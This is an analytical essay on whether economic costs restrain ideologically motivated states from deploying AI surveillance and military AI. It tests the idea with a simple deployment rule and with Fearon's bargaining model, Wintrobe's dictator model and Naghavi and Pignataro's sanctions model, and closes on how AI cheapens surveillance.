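# Do economic costs restrain how ideologically driven states use advanced AI?

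## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch their own populations and to fight their enemies. AI surveillance is the use of AI to identify, track or flag people. Examples include cameras that recognise faces, software that censors messages automatically, and programs that predict where crime will happen or who will commit it. Military AI is AI used in weapons, targeting, intelligence, planning or cyber operations. To use either, a government has to buy chips and cameras and pay engineers, and it may lose far more if investors leave, other states impose sanctions or skilled people emigrate.

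Many forecasts assume that such losses restrain governments. Some analysts think this assumption fails for ideologically motivated states, meaning states whose rulers value a religious, national or political doctrine for its own sake, not only as a means to wealth or staying in power. If these analysts are right, the forecasts understate how far such states will go with AI, and threats of economic punishment will deter them less than those making the threats expect.

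### The claim and the reply

In its full form the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some rulers value a doctrine for its own sake.

2. Such rulers discount economic loss to their countries.

3. Restraint in the use of AI rests on economic loss. (Restraint here means a state's decision not to deploy, to limit or to withdraw a use of AI that it could afford.)

Conclusion: nothing will restrain these rulers in their use of AI.

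David Althaus and co-authors (2026) defend something close to the first two premises in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about what fanatical rulers could do with very advanced AI. They argue that fanatical regimes prioritize weapons over consumption, that autocrats can inflict hardship for decades without much political pressure, and that fanaticism makes wars harder to avoid. They expect AI to strengthen mass surveillance, propaganda and censorship enough that such regimes may easily crush internal opposition. But they stop well short of the conclusion above, and spend much of the essay on reasons why fanatical states will probably lose out to open ones.

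People who reject the claim argue that rulers' beliefs, even sincere ones, decide little once acting on them becomes expensive. On their account, governments with fierce doctrines have often changed course when costs rose, then reinterpreted the doctrine to allow it. They explain most of what such governments do by regime survival, the rulers' aim of staying in power, which is a simpler motive. Regime survival can look like ideology from outside, because a ruler who jails critics to keep his job will buy the same cameras as one who jails them as heretics. If regime survival predicts the purchase, calling the state ideological adds little to the explanation.

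Althaus and co-authors themselves supply some evidence for this side. Stalin and Hitler cooperated for almost two years, although each was a mortal enemy according to the other's doctrine. The Chinese Communist Party gave up Mao's programme and turned to what Althaus and co-authors call "pragmatic technocracy". Fanatical regimes have also tended to shield the fields that matter most for power, especially weapons development, from ideology and let people there reason from evidence.

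Two of the premises need more precise wording before anyone can test them. "Discount" in premise 2 could mean that rulers ignore economic loss altogether, or only that they give it less weight than other rulers do. If it means they ignore loss, the conclusion follows from the premises, but few real rulers may fit the description. Many rulers fit the weaker meaning, but it supports only a weaker conclusion, roughly that these rulers will accept larger losses before they stop.

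Premise 3 is doubtful as it stands. A court ruling, an election, fear of a rival's retaliation or technical failure can each stop a use of AI that would have cost very little. Doctrine can stop it too. The Taliban have repeatedly cut off the internet across large areas of Afghanistan to "prevent immorality", according to Althaus and co-authors. These shutdowns support premise 2 because they were costly and done for doctrine, but shutting down a network also stops any surveillance that runs on it.

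### A rule for deployment

Cost-benefit reasoning means choosing an action only if its expected gains, as the ruler values them, exceed its expected costs. Those gains need not be financial. For example, a government that wants women to cover their hair can compare camera suppliers, estimate the price of each arrest, pick the cheapest system that works, and go ahead knowing that tourism will suffer. It has weighed the costs carefully and ranked doctrine above economic growth. Cost-benefit reasoning allows that ranking, so a state can be ideological without being irrational.

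A simple rule makes the parts visible. A ruler deploys a system if

security gain + ideological gain > cost weight × economic cost.

The security gain is the added safety the ruler expects against foreign and domestic enemies, including regime survival. The ideological gain is the value the ruler places on advancing the doctrine for its own sake. The cost weight is how much the ruler cares about one unit of economic loss to the country. A ruler with a weight of zero does not care about such losses at all.

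Suppose that a surveillance system brings a security gain of 4 and an ideological gain of 3, and costs the country 10, all in arbitrary units. A ruler with a cost weight of 1 compares 7 with 10 and refrains, while one with a weight of 0.5 compares 7 with 5 and deploys. The break-even weight is 0.7, so any ruler with a lower weight deploys the system.

As the cost rises, the ruler with a weight of 1 stops once it exceeds 7, and the ruler with a weight of 0.5 stops once it exceeds 14. Halving the weight doubles the cost needed to stop the ruler, but only a ruler with a weight of exactly zero would continue at any cost. This example illustrates the weak reading of premise 2. Even on that reading, the weight matters in practice, because a sanction that imposes a cost of 10 would stop the first ruler but not the second.

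Under this rule, doctrine can favor deployment either by lowering the cost weight, as premise 2 says, or by adding to the gains. Without the ideological gain, the ruler with a cost weight of 0.5 would compare a gain of 4 with a weighted cost of 5 and refrain. Doctrine therefore changes this ruler's decision without changing how much the ruler minds a loss. A corrupt ruler with no doctrine and a cost weight of 0.3 would compare the same gain of 4 with a weighted cost of 3 and deploy. An observer who sees only that both governments bought the system cannot tell which ruler is ideological and which is corrupt.

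Economic loss can also restrain a ruler who does not care about the loss itself. Suppose a loss of 10 would cause unrest that the ruler counts as 8 units of lost security. The security gain falls from 4 to −4, the left side of the rule comes to −1, and even a ruler with a cost weight of zero refrains. So a government's retreat under economic pressure does not prove that its rulers care about their citizens' poverty, since they may fear only the unrest it could cause.

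### Four reasons why costs fail to restrain

"Costs did not stop them" describes at least four situations, which call for different responses from anyone who wants to change the ruler's mind.

- The value is not tradable. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods. If surveillance of unbelievers serves such a value, raising the price changes nothing until the money runs out, and an offer of payment fails whatever its size. Althaus and co-authors add that people who see a sacred value violated may regard the present state of things as infinitely bad, and so believe they have nothing left to lose.

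- The ruler will pay a high price. Here there is a sum that works, and a ruler who gets near it should show signs of strain, such as delays, a smaller programme, a cheaper substitute or an interest in bargaining. Many values that people call sacred probably belong here. Althaus and co-authors give the example of secular governments and human rights: in hostage negotiations these governments do put a price on them, though a very high one.

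- The costs fall on other people. A ruler whose own income and safety do not depend on the national economy has a low cost weight with or without a doctrine. A general loss of output will not move this ruler, but a smaller loss aimed at the ruler's family, guards or business partners may. Elected governments can be in the same position when the people who bear the cost are foreigners, or a minority whose votes they do not need.

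- The ruler misjudges the costs. Return to the ruler with a cost weight of 1, who refrains at a cost of 10. If this ruler believes the cost is 5, the system goes ahead. The prediction is a reversal once the true figure becomes clear, and better information should achieve more than threats. Althaus and co-authors put the roughly 30 million deaths of Mao's Great Leap Forward, China's forced industrial and farming campaign, in this class: unintended results of delusional theories about agriculture. They also argue that dogmatic regimes censor debate and replace experts with loyalists, which ought to make the reversal slower.

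In practice, it is hard to tell a ruler who would never trade away a value from one who would do so only at a very high cost. If the cost imposed is 10, a ruler who would stop at 14 behaves exactly like one who would never stop, and most historical cases show only how rulers responded to the costs they actually faced. For many stubborn governments, we therefore know only that the costs imposed so far have not stopped them.

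Only two of these explanations have much to do with doctrine: rulers may refuse to trade a value for any economic gain, or may trade it only for a large one. Rulers without a doctrine also often push costs onto others or misjudge them. A case in which costs failed to restrain a theocracy therefore supports the claim only if neither cost-shifting nor misjudgment explains it.

### The budget constraint

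The deployment rule describes what a ruler wants to do, but the state must also be able to pay for it. This limit, the budget constraint, applies even to a ruler who does not care about costs. If the system costs 10 and the state can raise only 8, the state cannot get it, whatever the ruler's cost weight.

North Korea is the clearest example. Althaus and co-authors put its economy at about $30 billion and estimate that it spends around 25% of that on its military and nuclear programme, while many of its citizens are malnourished. Such a large share suggests a very low cost weight. But it comes to only about $7.5 billion a year, which has to cover soldiers, missiles and warheads before any of it goes to AI. Althaus and co-authors judge it close to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in the AI race.

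Restraint, as defined above, applies only to things a state could afford, so a poor state that lacks an advanced system has not thereby shown restraint. Its poverty also does not show that economic pressure changes its rulers' minds. Sanctions and export controls can work on such a state by limiting what it can buy, without changing what its rulers want. Althaus and co-authors favour controls on computing power for roughly this reason, since the controls would keep the hardware from fanatical rulers without having to persuade them.

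Some losses caused by doctrine limit what a ruler can do whether or not he cares about them. Nazi Germany, for example, drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom then worked for its enemies. The essay also attributes the failure of the German nuclear programme partly to the rejection of relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics".

However, cost does not always keep a state from getting advanced AI. A state can steal what it cannot buy, and AI is unusually exposed to theft because a finished model is a set of files (its "weights") that a thief can copy. An ally may also hand over the technology. And if the cost of a system falls from 10 to 6, the poor state can afford it on its budget of 8, even though its ruler has not changed.

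### Which states count as ideological

To test the claim, somebody has to say which states it is about. Althaus and co-authors offer one classification, made in February 2026. They look for fanaticism, which they define by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. They find only three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern, namely Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these hold about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its GDP. (The Houthis in Yemen would qualify too, but theirs is not a recognised state.)

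The authors describe China as largely pragmatic, though authoritarian and strict about ideological conformity. They guess that between 5 and 25% of Communist Party members are true believers, and cite a Pew Research Center finding that 40% of members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. They point to Russian propaganda that mixes religious themes with nationalist myth. They also see worrying tendencies in several democracies. In India, Hindu nationalism increasingly shapes policy. Religious or ethno-nationalist movements have often contributed to democratic backsliding in Israel and Turkey. In the United States, the main political camps increasingly treat each other as threats to the country's existence. The authors say they are not experts on these countries and expect reasonable observers to disagree.

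If the list is right, the strong form of the claim concerns a very small share of the world's economy, and probably an even smaller share of its AI. But fanaticism is narrower than ideological motivation. A government can value a doctrine for its own sake without hating anyone, as a democracy does when it gives up export earnings to protest against a massacre abroad. By this wider definition most states are ideological about something, so the useful question is how much the doctrine influences a given decision.

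Readers raised the sharpest objections to the classification in the discussion under the essay. A Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology argued that danger also comes from confident worldviews that present themselves as rational and universal, citing Indonesia in 1965–66, where anti-communist purges killed between 500,000 and 1 million people with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. Althaus agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but blamed a fanatical anti-communism that betrayed liberal principles. Another commenter asked whether this was a "no true Scotsman" defence, since Marxists say the same about Stalin. Althaus answered that the cases differ in structure because democracies commit atrocities by evading their own safeguards, often in secret, while a Leninist party abolishes such checks by design. In a democracy, Althaus argued,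 courts, elections and a free press can expose the crime later.

Althaus has a point about correction but concedes a good deal on the question of costs. If fanatical anti-communism drove American policy in Indonesia, then a doctrine can take over one area of a democracy's policy while elections and courts continue, and correction can come long after the killing. That is a reason to classify decisions, or at least areas of policy, and to be wary of classifying whole countries by their constitutions.

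The argument could also be circular. Althaus has faced a version of this charge over the essay's table of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, which counts only intentional mass killing and links eight of them to fanaticism. Althaus replied that people also kill deliberately for strategy, resources or personal megalomania, so the result could have been different. That seems right about the table, but the claim about costs is more open to the charge. If an observer calls a state ideological because it ignored costs, then "ideological states ignore costs" is true by definition and predicts nothing.

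The essay's labels differ in how much they depend on the way a state responds to economic loss. For Iran, it cites a supreme leader with constitutional authority accountable only to God, official slogans and a morality police, all of which an observer can record without knowing how Iran responds to such loss. For North Korea, the evidence includes the population's hunger and poverty, which is closer to circular reasoning. The same mistake can occur with the label "pragmatic". Part of the case for calling China pragmatic is that its government pursued growth. If every doctrinaire government that gives way to costs is called pragmatic for doing so, no retreat could count against the claim.

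To avoid circularity, a test should first classify a government as ideologically driven or not, using evidence unrelated to costs, and then examine what the government did when economic costs rose. Founding texts, constitutions, school curricula and what leaders wrote before they held office can all be used for this, including for elected governments. Hitler set out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he came to power, and Lenin was calling for a war of extermination in 1906, so an observer could have classified both men before either ran a national economy.

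## Formal models of rulers who put doctrine above wealth

The deployment rule treats a ruler as deciding alone, but rulers face other governments, which may prefer paying them off to fighting them, and subjects, who may obey or revolt. Three formal models include these other players and help show whether economic loss can restrain a ruler who does not care about it. None of them is about AI, but a government that builds autonomous weapons or automates its censorship faces the same rivals and subjects.

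### Fearon's bargaining model of war

War destroys things that both sides value. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand, so it is puzzling that wars happen at all. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, under fairly weak assumptions, there is always a bargaining range, a set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

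Suppose two rulers, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A would rather settle than fight if A gets more than 50, and B would rather settle if B gets more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both. This range is 20 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs.

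If A's cost weight is zero, war is worth 60 to A, because A subtracts nothing for losses. The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war shrinks to between 60 and 70, but it does not disappear, because B still cares about its own losses and will make concessions to avoid them. A now rejects offers of 55 but has no reason to reject 65. The model therefore predicts that rulers who are indifferent to costs will extract larger concessions, not that they will fight whenever they can.

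Doctrine may also raise the value a ruler places on the territory. If A considers it holy and values it at 300, a cost of 10 is only a third as large relative to that value, and the smallest share A will accept rises from 50 to about 57. This minimum never passes 60, however much A values the territory. Fearon's cost term covers both effects because it measures the costs of war relative to what a side could gain. A ruler who hardly minds losses therefore bargains in the same way as one who minds them but badly wants the territory.

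The bargaining range closes only if A wants something other than the territory. Fearon's result does not cover states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, "as a consumption good". Suppose A's doctrine makes holy war a duty, and A values the fighting itself at 15, net of any losses it cares about. War is now worth 75 to A, but B will concede at most 70, so no settlement exists. If A valued fighting at only 5, it would demand 65 and could get it. Bargaining becomes impossible only when the value A places on fighting exceeds B's cost of war.

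Indifference to cost therefore does not by itself make war inevitable, but it leaves less room for error. Suppose A wrongly believes that the chance of winning is 75%. If A counts costs in full, A demands 65, which B can still accept. If A ignores costs, A demands 75 and the rulers fight. In general, the bargaining range closes if A overestimates the odds by more than 20 percentage points when counting costs in full, or by more than 10 when ignoring them.

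Attitudes to risk also affect whether a settlement is possible. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling with its territory, and points out that if both actively dislike it, settlements exist even when neither cares about the costs of war. A ruler who enjoys gambling can rule out a settlement. If A's satisfaction rises with the square of the share A holds, so that half the territory is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, A demands about 71 even while counting costs in full, which is just above B's limit. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler who repeatedly risks the state and the regime, doubts that many have existed, and names Hitler as a possible exception.

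### Does fanaticism worsen the causes of war?

The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists five causes of war, drawn mainly from Fearon and the economist Christopher Blattman. It argues that fanaticism worsens four of them: overconfidence, sacred values, leaders who escape the losses from war, and commitment problems. The exception is private information. We can check each step against the numbers above.

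**Overconfidence.** Fanatics may expect to win because they believe that God or history is on their side. The essay's example is ISIS, the jihadist group that tried to build a caliphate in Iraq and Syria from 2014. It had a budget of perhaps $2 billion and fought a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions on its military. This step is sound, because a large enough error about the odds closes the bargaining range. But the same error would also lead a ruler who hated every loss to fight. Overconfidence can therefore explain how doctrine causes wars, but it isn't evidence that doctrinaire rulers discount costs. Leaders who aren't fanatics can be overconfident too. Fearon notes that leaders may come to believe nationalist rhetoric about the superior courage of their own soldiers, and elected leaders often hear such rhetoric.

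**Sacred values.** According to the essay, someone who treats a thing as infinitely valuable will accept no concession in exchange for it. As the example showed, infinite value still leaves a bargaining range if the thing can be divided, because A might lose all of it in a war. The argument therefore also has to assume that a part is worthless to A. Even if the prize is a single shrine, B could keep it and pay A between 50 and 70, or the two could draw lots that give A a 50 to 70% chance of getting it. War follows only if A rejects both offers. Rejecting the lots seems strange if A is willing to fight, since war is also a gamble and kills people. But whoever loses the draw can still start a war, so lots settle the dispute only if someone can enforce the result.

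Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of his three explanations for war, because rulers can nearly always add money or other issues to a deal. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. When rulers cannot make such deals, Fearon expects the obstacle to be mostly domestic politics, and he mentions the rise of nationalism as one reason leaders can no longer trade territory so easily. This partly supports the essay, since nationalism is a doctrine and it removed some peaceful options, though it did so in democracies as well.

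Two of the essay's own cases fit Fearon's view better than the idea of a ruler who will not bargain. Yitzhak Rabin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt were willing to compromise over land that many considered holy, and religious extremists on their own sides murdered them for it. A third case, imperial Japan, arguably treated surrender as unthinkable and held out after losing its navy, its air force and Hiroshima, but it surrendered after the second atomic bomb. That looks more like a state that would concede only after extreme losses than one that would never concede. Experiments can test whether people who hold sacred values really do refuse money.

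A leader who escapes the costs of war, such as an autocrat safe in a bunker while soldiers die, has a cost weight near zero. This is the second case in the example, where the range of 60 to 70 remains.

Althaus and co-authors add that under a fanatical ideology the population may want war as much as its leaders do. They cite Japanese soldiers who saw death for the emperor as the highest honour, and the tens of thousands of volunteers from over eighty countries who joined ISIS. In such cases war cannot be caused by a divergence between the interests of leaders and people. If these people value the fighting itself, they are in the position of the ruler who demands 75. This is probably the strongest part of the essay's case, but it is hard to establish, because volunteers may care only about winning.

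Rulers have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. According to the essay, fanaticism probably doesn't make this problem worse, except perhaps by making rulers more tolerant of risk. The example suggests that it can. Suppose that A will accept 50 if it counts costs but nothing below 60 if it ignores them, and that B must make a single offer without knowing which is true. If B offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If B offers 50, it keeps 50 if A counts costs but gets a war worth 30 if A ignores them. When B thinks A is more likely than not to count costs, it does better on average by offering 50, which leads to war if A ignores costs.

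In that situation, A would have accepted 60, and B would have preferred offering 60 to fighting. They fight because B could not tell whether A was a fanatic or an ordinary ruler. Asking A does not help much, because an ordinary ruler who would accept 50 can get 60 by passing as a fanatic. Uncertainty about a ruler's cost weight can therefore cause a war that would not happen if the cost weight were openly known to be zero.

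A commitment problem may lead two sides to fight even when they see a deal they both like, because one of them could break it later. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and B expects A's chance of winning to rise from 60% to 90% by next year. A will then refuse anything below 80, so B can hope for 20 at most. If only the later division matters, B does better to fight now, for an expected 30, whatever A promises today. B makes this choice even though both rulers count their costs in full.

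The essay argues that fanatics' threats are more credible than their promises because fanatics already believe their enemies deserve punishment. It cites the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union, which seems to have broken out partly because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop at the few islands he asked for. Fearon's explanation of the same war does not require a fanatic. Ceding the islands would have put Stalin in a stronger position to demand more, and nobody could have enforced a promise not to. A hostile doctrine may well deepen such distrust, but it is one source among several. Any state whose power is growing quickly will have trouble making believable promises.

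A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the forum LessWrong argued that an imbalance of power made the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism possible, and that ideology often merely accompanies such events. Althaus replied that costly wars become more likely when rivals are about equally strong. Fearon's model, as it stands, supports neither view. If A's chance of winning is 90%, the settlements both sides prefer to war give A between 80 and 100, a range that is still 20 wide. The balance of power determines how much each side gets, and a change in it can cause a war, but no particular balance eliminates these settlements. A weak side may still suffer terribly under a settlement it accepted to avoid war.

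The essay is right that doctrine can make war more likely, but mostly for reasons unrelated to how much rulers care about costs. Only the third of its four mechanisms works directly by making rulers care less about losses, and it cannot eliminate every settlement that both sides prefer to war unless another mechanism is also present.

### Wintrobe's two dictators

A ruler who is safe from foreign enemies still has to control the population. *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe, 1990) compares two extreme types of dictator. The tinpot wants to spend as little as possible on staying in office so that he can enjoy palaces and Swiss bank accounts. The totalitarian wants as much power over the population as possible. Both depend on loyalty and repression.

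Wintrobe's totalitarian ruler maximises power. This is a reasonable stand-in for pursuing a doctrine, because a ruler who wants to remake society needs a great deal of power over people to do it. But it describes equally well a ruler who simply likes power and has no doctrine.

A simplified version of Wintrobe's model shows why the two respond differently to the economy. Let goodwill be the loyalty people would give a ruler who did not repress them, and suppose it rises with prosperity. Each unit of repression destroys one unit of loyalty, and the ruler's power equals loyalty times repression.

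In good times goodwill is 10. The tinpot needs a power of 16 to stay in office and chooses the least repression that will provide it, which is 2 units (loyalty is then 8, and 8 × 2 = 16). The totalitarian wants as much power as possible and chooses 5 units of repression, which leaves loyalty at 5 and gives a power of 25.

Then a recession cuts goodwill to 8. The tinpot now needs 4 units of repression to reach 16, twice as many as before. The totalitarian cuts repression from 5 units to 4, because keeping it at 5 would leave only 3 units of loyalty and give him 15 units of power instead of 16. When prosperity returns, the tinpot reduces repression and the totalitarian increases it again.

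The totalitarian in the example has no interest in wealth and reduces repression only because poorer subjects are less loyal. Economic loss therefore again restrains a ruler who does not mind the loss itself. If the model is right, sanctions would reduce repression under the totalitarian, who most resembles an ideologue, and increase it under the tinpot, who rules to enrich himself. Trade and aid would do the reverse. If AI surveillance behaves like other repression, totalitarian governments should expand it in boom years and tinpots should expand it in downturns.

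In this example, an observer who saw only the recession could not tell the two dictators apart, because both apply 4 units of repression and have a power of 16. The observer would also need to know how their figures had changed from the year before.

The prediction is uncertain, partly because few real dictators are pure types. The Independent Review's 1999 review of Wintrobe's later book on dictatorship describes a more general model in which rulers maximise a weighted average of power and personal consumption. A ruler between these extremes could respond to a recession in either direction, depending on a weight that nobody has observed.

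The source of a regime's income also matters. In a later model from Capéau, the dictator's income comes from exporting a single crop. Paying the growers more buys their loyalty, while the gap between the world price and the price they receive pays for repression. When the world price changes, a dictator who wants only power may adjust either the growers' pay or the level of repression, and such dictators can be benevolent, tyrannical or totalitarian in the model. So even a ruler who cares only about power will not necessarily respond to prosperity with more repression.

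According to Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed*, another review of the book, Wintrobe argues that the shah of Iran, overthrown in the 1979 revolution, made the "classic error" of a tinpot by relaxing repression as the economy worsened. This contradicts the theory's prediction that tinpots repress more in bad times, though it may be sound advice to dictators. If the error is common enough to be a classic, then tinpots often do the opposite of what the theory predicts, and treating these cases as errors makes the theory difficult to refute.

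### When sanctions make a theocracy more religious

*Theocracy and Resilience Against Economic Sanctions* (Naghavi and Pignataro, 2015) comes closest to addressing whether economic pressure works on a religious state. It models a government, a population divided into two groups, and a foreign power that decides whether to impose sanctions.

What each of them wants is as follows:

- Materialists care only about consumption, which is their income minus tax.

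- Religious citizens care about consumption too, but also get satisfaction from the religious laws, goods and services that the state supplies. Each further addition brings them less satisfaction than the one before.

- The government wants money. Its payoff rises with its rents (chiefly from oil and other natural resources) and with its tax revenue after the cost of collection, and falls with the cost of supplying religion. Taxes are cheaper to collect when the state supplies more religion, because religion makes the taxes seem legitimate, and when more of the population is religious.

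The government's payoff contains no term for doctrine. The rulers run a theocracy, but they supply religion because it raises their payoff, so they are not ideologically motivated in the sense used here.

Sanctions reduce both the government's rents and everyone's income. To make up for lost rents the government can raise taxes, but materialists will resist. They would like to abolish both the tax and the state religion, while the religious defend the two together. Each group's strength in this contest is its share of the population multiplied by how far its wellbeing lies from a fixed benchmark, which is the least that keeps the religious loyal. Materialists fight harder the further they fall below the benchmark, and the religious fight harder the further they are above it. The government can raise the tax until the two sides are equally strong, which gives

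tax = income + (religious share × value of religion) − benchmark,

where the value of religion is the satisfaction a religious citizen gets from what the state supplies.

Suppose income is 10, the benchmark is 11, 60% of people are religious, and they value the state's religion at 10. The government can then collect a tax of 10 + 6 − 11 = 5. If sanctions cut income to 7, the tax falls to 2. To get back to 5, the government has to supply enough religion to raise its value from 10 to 15. The added religion compensates its supporters for their lost income, and they keep defending the tax.

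This works only if enough people are devout. If just 10% of the population were religious, the government in the example could collect no tax even before sanctions. Naghavi and Pignataro suggest this is why sanctions may have helped a little to end apartheid in South Africa, where the government's white supporters were a small part of the population.

In the model so far, sanctions only make the state more religious. But the foreign power treats more religion as defiance and becomes more likely to impose or keep sanctions. The government therefore weighs what extra religion brings in against the sanctions it may provoke. Suppose that a given increase in religion brings in 3 in tax, costs 1 to supply, and raises the probability of sanctions by 50 percentage points. If the economy is robust and sanctions would cost the government only 2, the expected damage is 1 and the total cost is 2, so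 the government goes ahead. If the economy is vulnerable and sanctions would cost 10, the expected damage is 5 and the total cost is 6, so the government moderates. The government moderates once sanctions would cost it more than 4.

The paper's main result is that the same rulers, without changing their goals, become more religious under mild pressure and less religious under severe pressure. Moderation is more likely when the state depends on oil, because sanctions then take away more of the government's income, and less likely when the population is devout.

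If the government in the example were a believer and also valued the extra religion for its own sake at 2, it would moderate only when the damage passed 8, instead of 4. It would resist some sanctions that would have moved the unbelieving government, but it would still moderate at a damage of 10. This fits the weaker reading of the claim about ideological states.

The later propositions concern the foreign power, which cannot see whether the target's economy is robust or vulnerable. Naghavi and Pignataro treat sanctions as correct against a robust target, which will hold out, and as a mistake against a vulnerable one, which is ready to comply. The foreign power starts with a belief about which type it faces, then observes whether the government moves towards or away from religious conservatism. It responds to this signal only if its starting belief is not too firm. For example, if sanctions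 cost the foreign power 0.4 of what a correct decision is worth, and the signal is right 80% of the time, the foreign power will follow the signal if it initially thought the probability of a robust target was between 14% and 73%. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, that range narrows to between 31% and 50%.

A foreign power that is 60% sure it faces a robust target would therefore lift sanctions after a clear sign of moderation but ignore a vague one. In the model, when signals are poor and the target has been defiant for years, sanctions continue even after the target becomes ready to comply.

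This also affects the target's incentives. If the vulnerable government, for which sanctions would cost 10, expects them whatever it does, extra religion no longer raises their probability. Supplying it is then worthwhile, because it brings in 3 and costs 1. The rulers mind the economic damage as much as before, but it no longer restrains them because they cannot avoid it by changing their policy. An outside observer could easily mistake this for fanatical indifference to costs.

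The foreign power learns the truth from the signal more easily here than B does in Fearon's model, because neither type of government gains by pretending. A robust government would lose 2 by feigning moderation and avoid only 1 in expected sanctions, and a vulnerable government would lose more by feigning defiance than it would gain. The foreign power can only impose or lift sanctions, so it has no concessions to offer a government that acts tough. Real negotiators do offer concessions, which gives rulers a reason to exaggerate their resolve, as in Fearon's model. Naghavi and Pignataro acknowledge that limiting the foreign power to a yes-or-no choice is a simplification that leaves out options such as military attack.

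The paper's historical examples are at most suggestive. Naghavi and Pignataro wrote with Iran in mind, and read its turn towards negotiation after the 2013 election as moderation under severe pressure. But because Iran inspired the model, it cannot also confirm it, and Iran's nuclear decisions had other causes as well. They also point to Cuba and North Korea, where decades of sanctions changed little. Those cases show persistence, but the model's distinctive prediction is that the state will supply *more* ideology as moderate sanctions begin to take effect, and the paper offers no measurements of this for either country.

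If the mechanism is real, it could extend to AI. Cameras that enforce a religious dress code are a religious service in the model's sense, because devout citizens value them and others resent them. A theocracy under sanctions it could bear might then expand such a system to please its supporters, and withdraw it when the economy was in serious danger and doing so would ease the sanctions.

### The cost weight is assumed

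All three models derive what follows from assumed preferences, so they cannot show which preferences real rulers have. The modeller chooses the values of Fearon's cost term and Wintrobe's taste for power, and forecasts that assume rulers weigh costs must also assume how much weight rulers give them.

It is also hard to infer a ruler's preferences from behaviour. If A refuses every offer below 60, A may be indifferent to the costs of war. But A would make the same demand if A fully counted a cost of 10 and believed the chance of victory was 70%, since 70 − 10 = 60. A might also value the territory so highly that the cost matters little, or might be bluffing and ready to settle for 50. Better intelligence about the military balance could change the mind of a ruler who counts the cost but expects a 70% chance of victory, but it would not sway one who is indifferent to costs.

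In Naghavi and Pignataro's model, a government with no beliefs of its own responds to sanctions with more religion and higher taxes, just as a government of true believers might. Defiance under sanctions is therefore weak evidence that rulers sincerely hold their doctrine.

Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, a single war started by a theocracy, or a single crisis it settled peacefully, is weak evidence of how its rulers weigh costs.

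To measure how much weight a ruler gives to economic costs, researchers would have to raise the cost of an action while holding the odds of success and the prize fixed, and see when the ruler changes course. Nobody can deliberately run this experiment on a government. Researchers can do something similar with individuals and hypothetical deals, and occasionally the same rulers face the same choice at several different costs, which comes close to the experiment.

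## How AI changes the price of repression and war

In the deployment example, two rulers expect the same gain of 7 (4 in security and 3 for the doctrine) from a surveillance system that costs 10, but only the ruler with a cost weight of 0.5 deploys it. If AI cuts the cost to 6, the ruler with a weight of 1 also deploys it, because the gain now exceeds the cost. Both rulers then act the same way even though they still weigh costs differently.

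A falling price can also widen the gap. Suppose a third ruler has no doctrine, expects only the security gain of 4 and has a cost weight of 1. At a cost of 20, none of the three deploys. The ruler with a weight of 0.5 deploys once the cost falls below 14, the ruler with the same doctrine and a weight of 1 below 7, and the ruler without a doctrine below 4. So as a technology gets cheaper, ideological states deploy it first, which widens the gap until the others follow. Whether AI is currently widening or narrowing the gap depends on how far the price has already fallen, which probably differs between technologies such as face recognition and autonomous weapons.

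It also matters which costs AI reduces. Suppose that 6 of the original 10 went on staff and equipment, and the other 4 were lost tourism and investment. AI can cut the 6 to 2, but the other 4 would remain. Even if the system cost nothing to run, the ruler without a doctrine would gain 4 and lose 4, and so have no reason to deploy it. Foreign governments can add to these outside losses, but after AI cuts the running costs to 2, it takes an extra penalty of 8 rather than 4 to stop the ruler with a weight of 0.5.

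### Cheaper watchers, soldiers and hackers

AI makes surveillance cheaper mainly by reducing the labour it requires. Suppose one officer can keep up with the messages of ten people. Reading everyone's messages in a city of a million takes 100,000 officers, more than almost any government could pay or trust. If software reads the messages first and flags one person in a hundred, officers need to check only 10,000 people, which takes 1,000 officers.

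States that were willing to pay could suppress dissent without AI. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used human watchers to keep dissent from taking root for decades, as Olvera (2024) points out in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*. AI mainly changes which states can afford such surveillance. The economist Martin Beraja told Olvera that AI surveillance gives cash-strapped autocracies and weak democracies the deterrent power of patrols without the expense of a patrol force.

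Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, also describe a dramatic drop in the cost and labour of surveillance, citing earlier research. They compared six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, including the reuse of administrative data for policing and human oversight that users ignore, under both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary significantly with the type of government. One would expect this result if cost no longer stopped most governments from using such systems. But the researchers chose systems that governments had already deployed, so their comparison cannot show which governments refrained.

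Cheap surveillance may also work less well than its buyers claim. Steven Feldstein, who interviewed security officials around the world, found that agencies often exaggerate what their systems can do and that rival departments fail to share data. The software has improved since he described these findings in 2024, but better software does not make rival departments cooperate. Even a system that barely works can deter people who believe in it, at least until enough of them test it.

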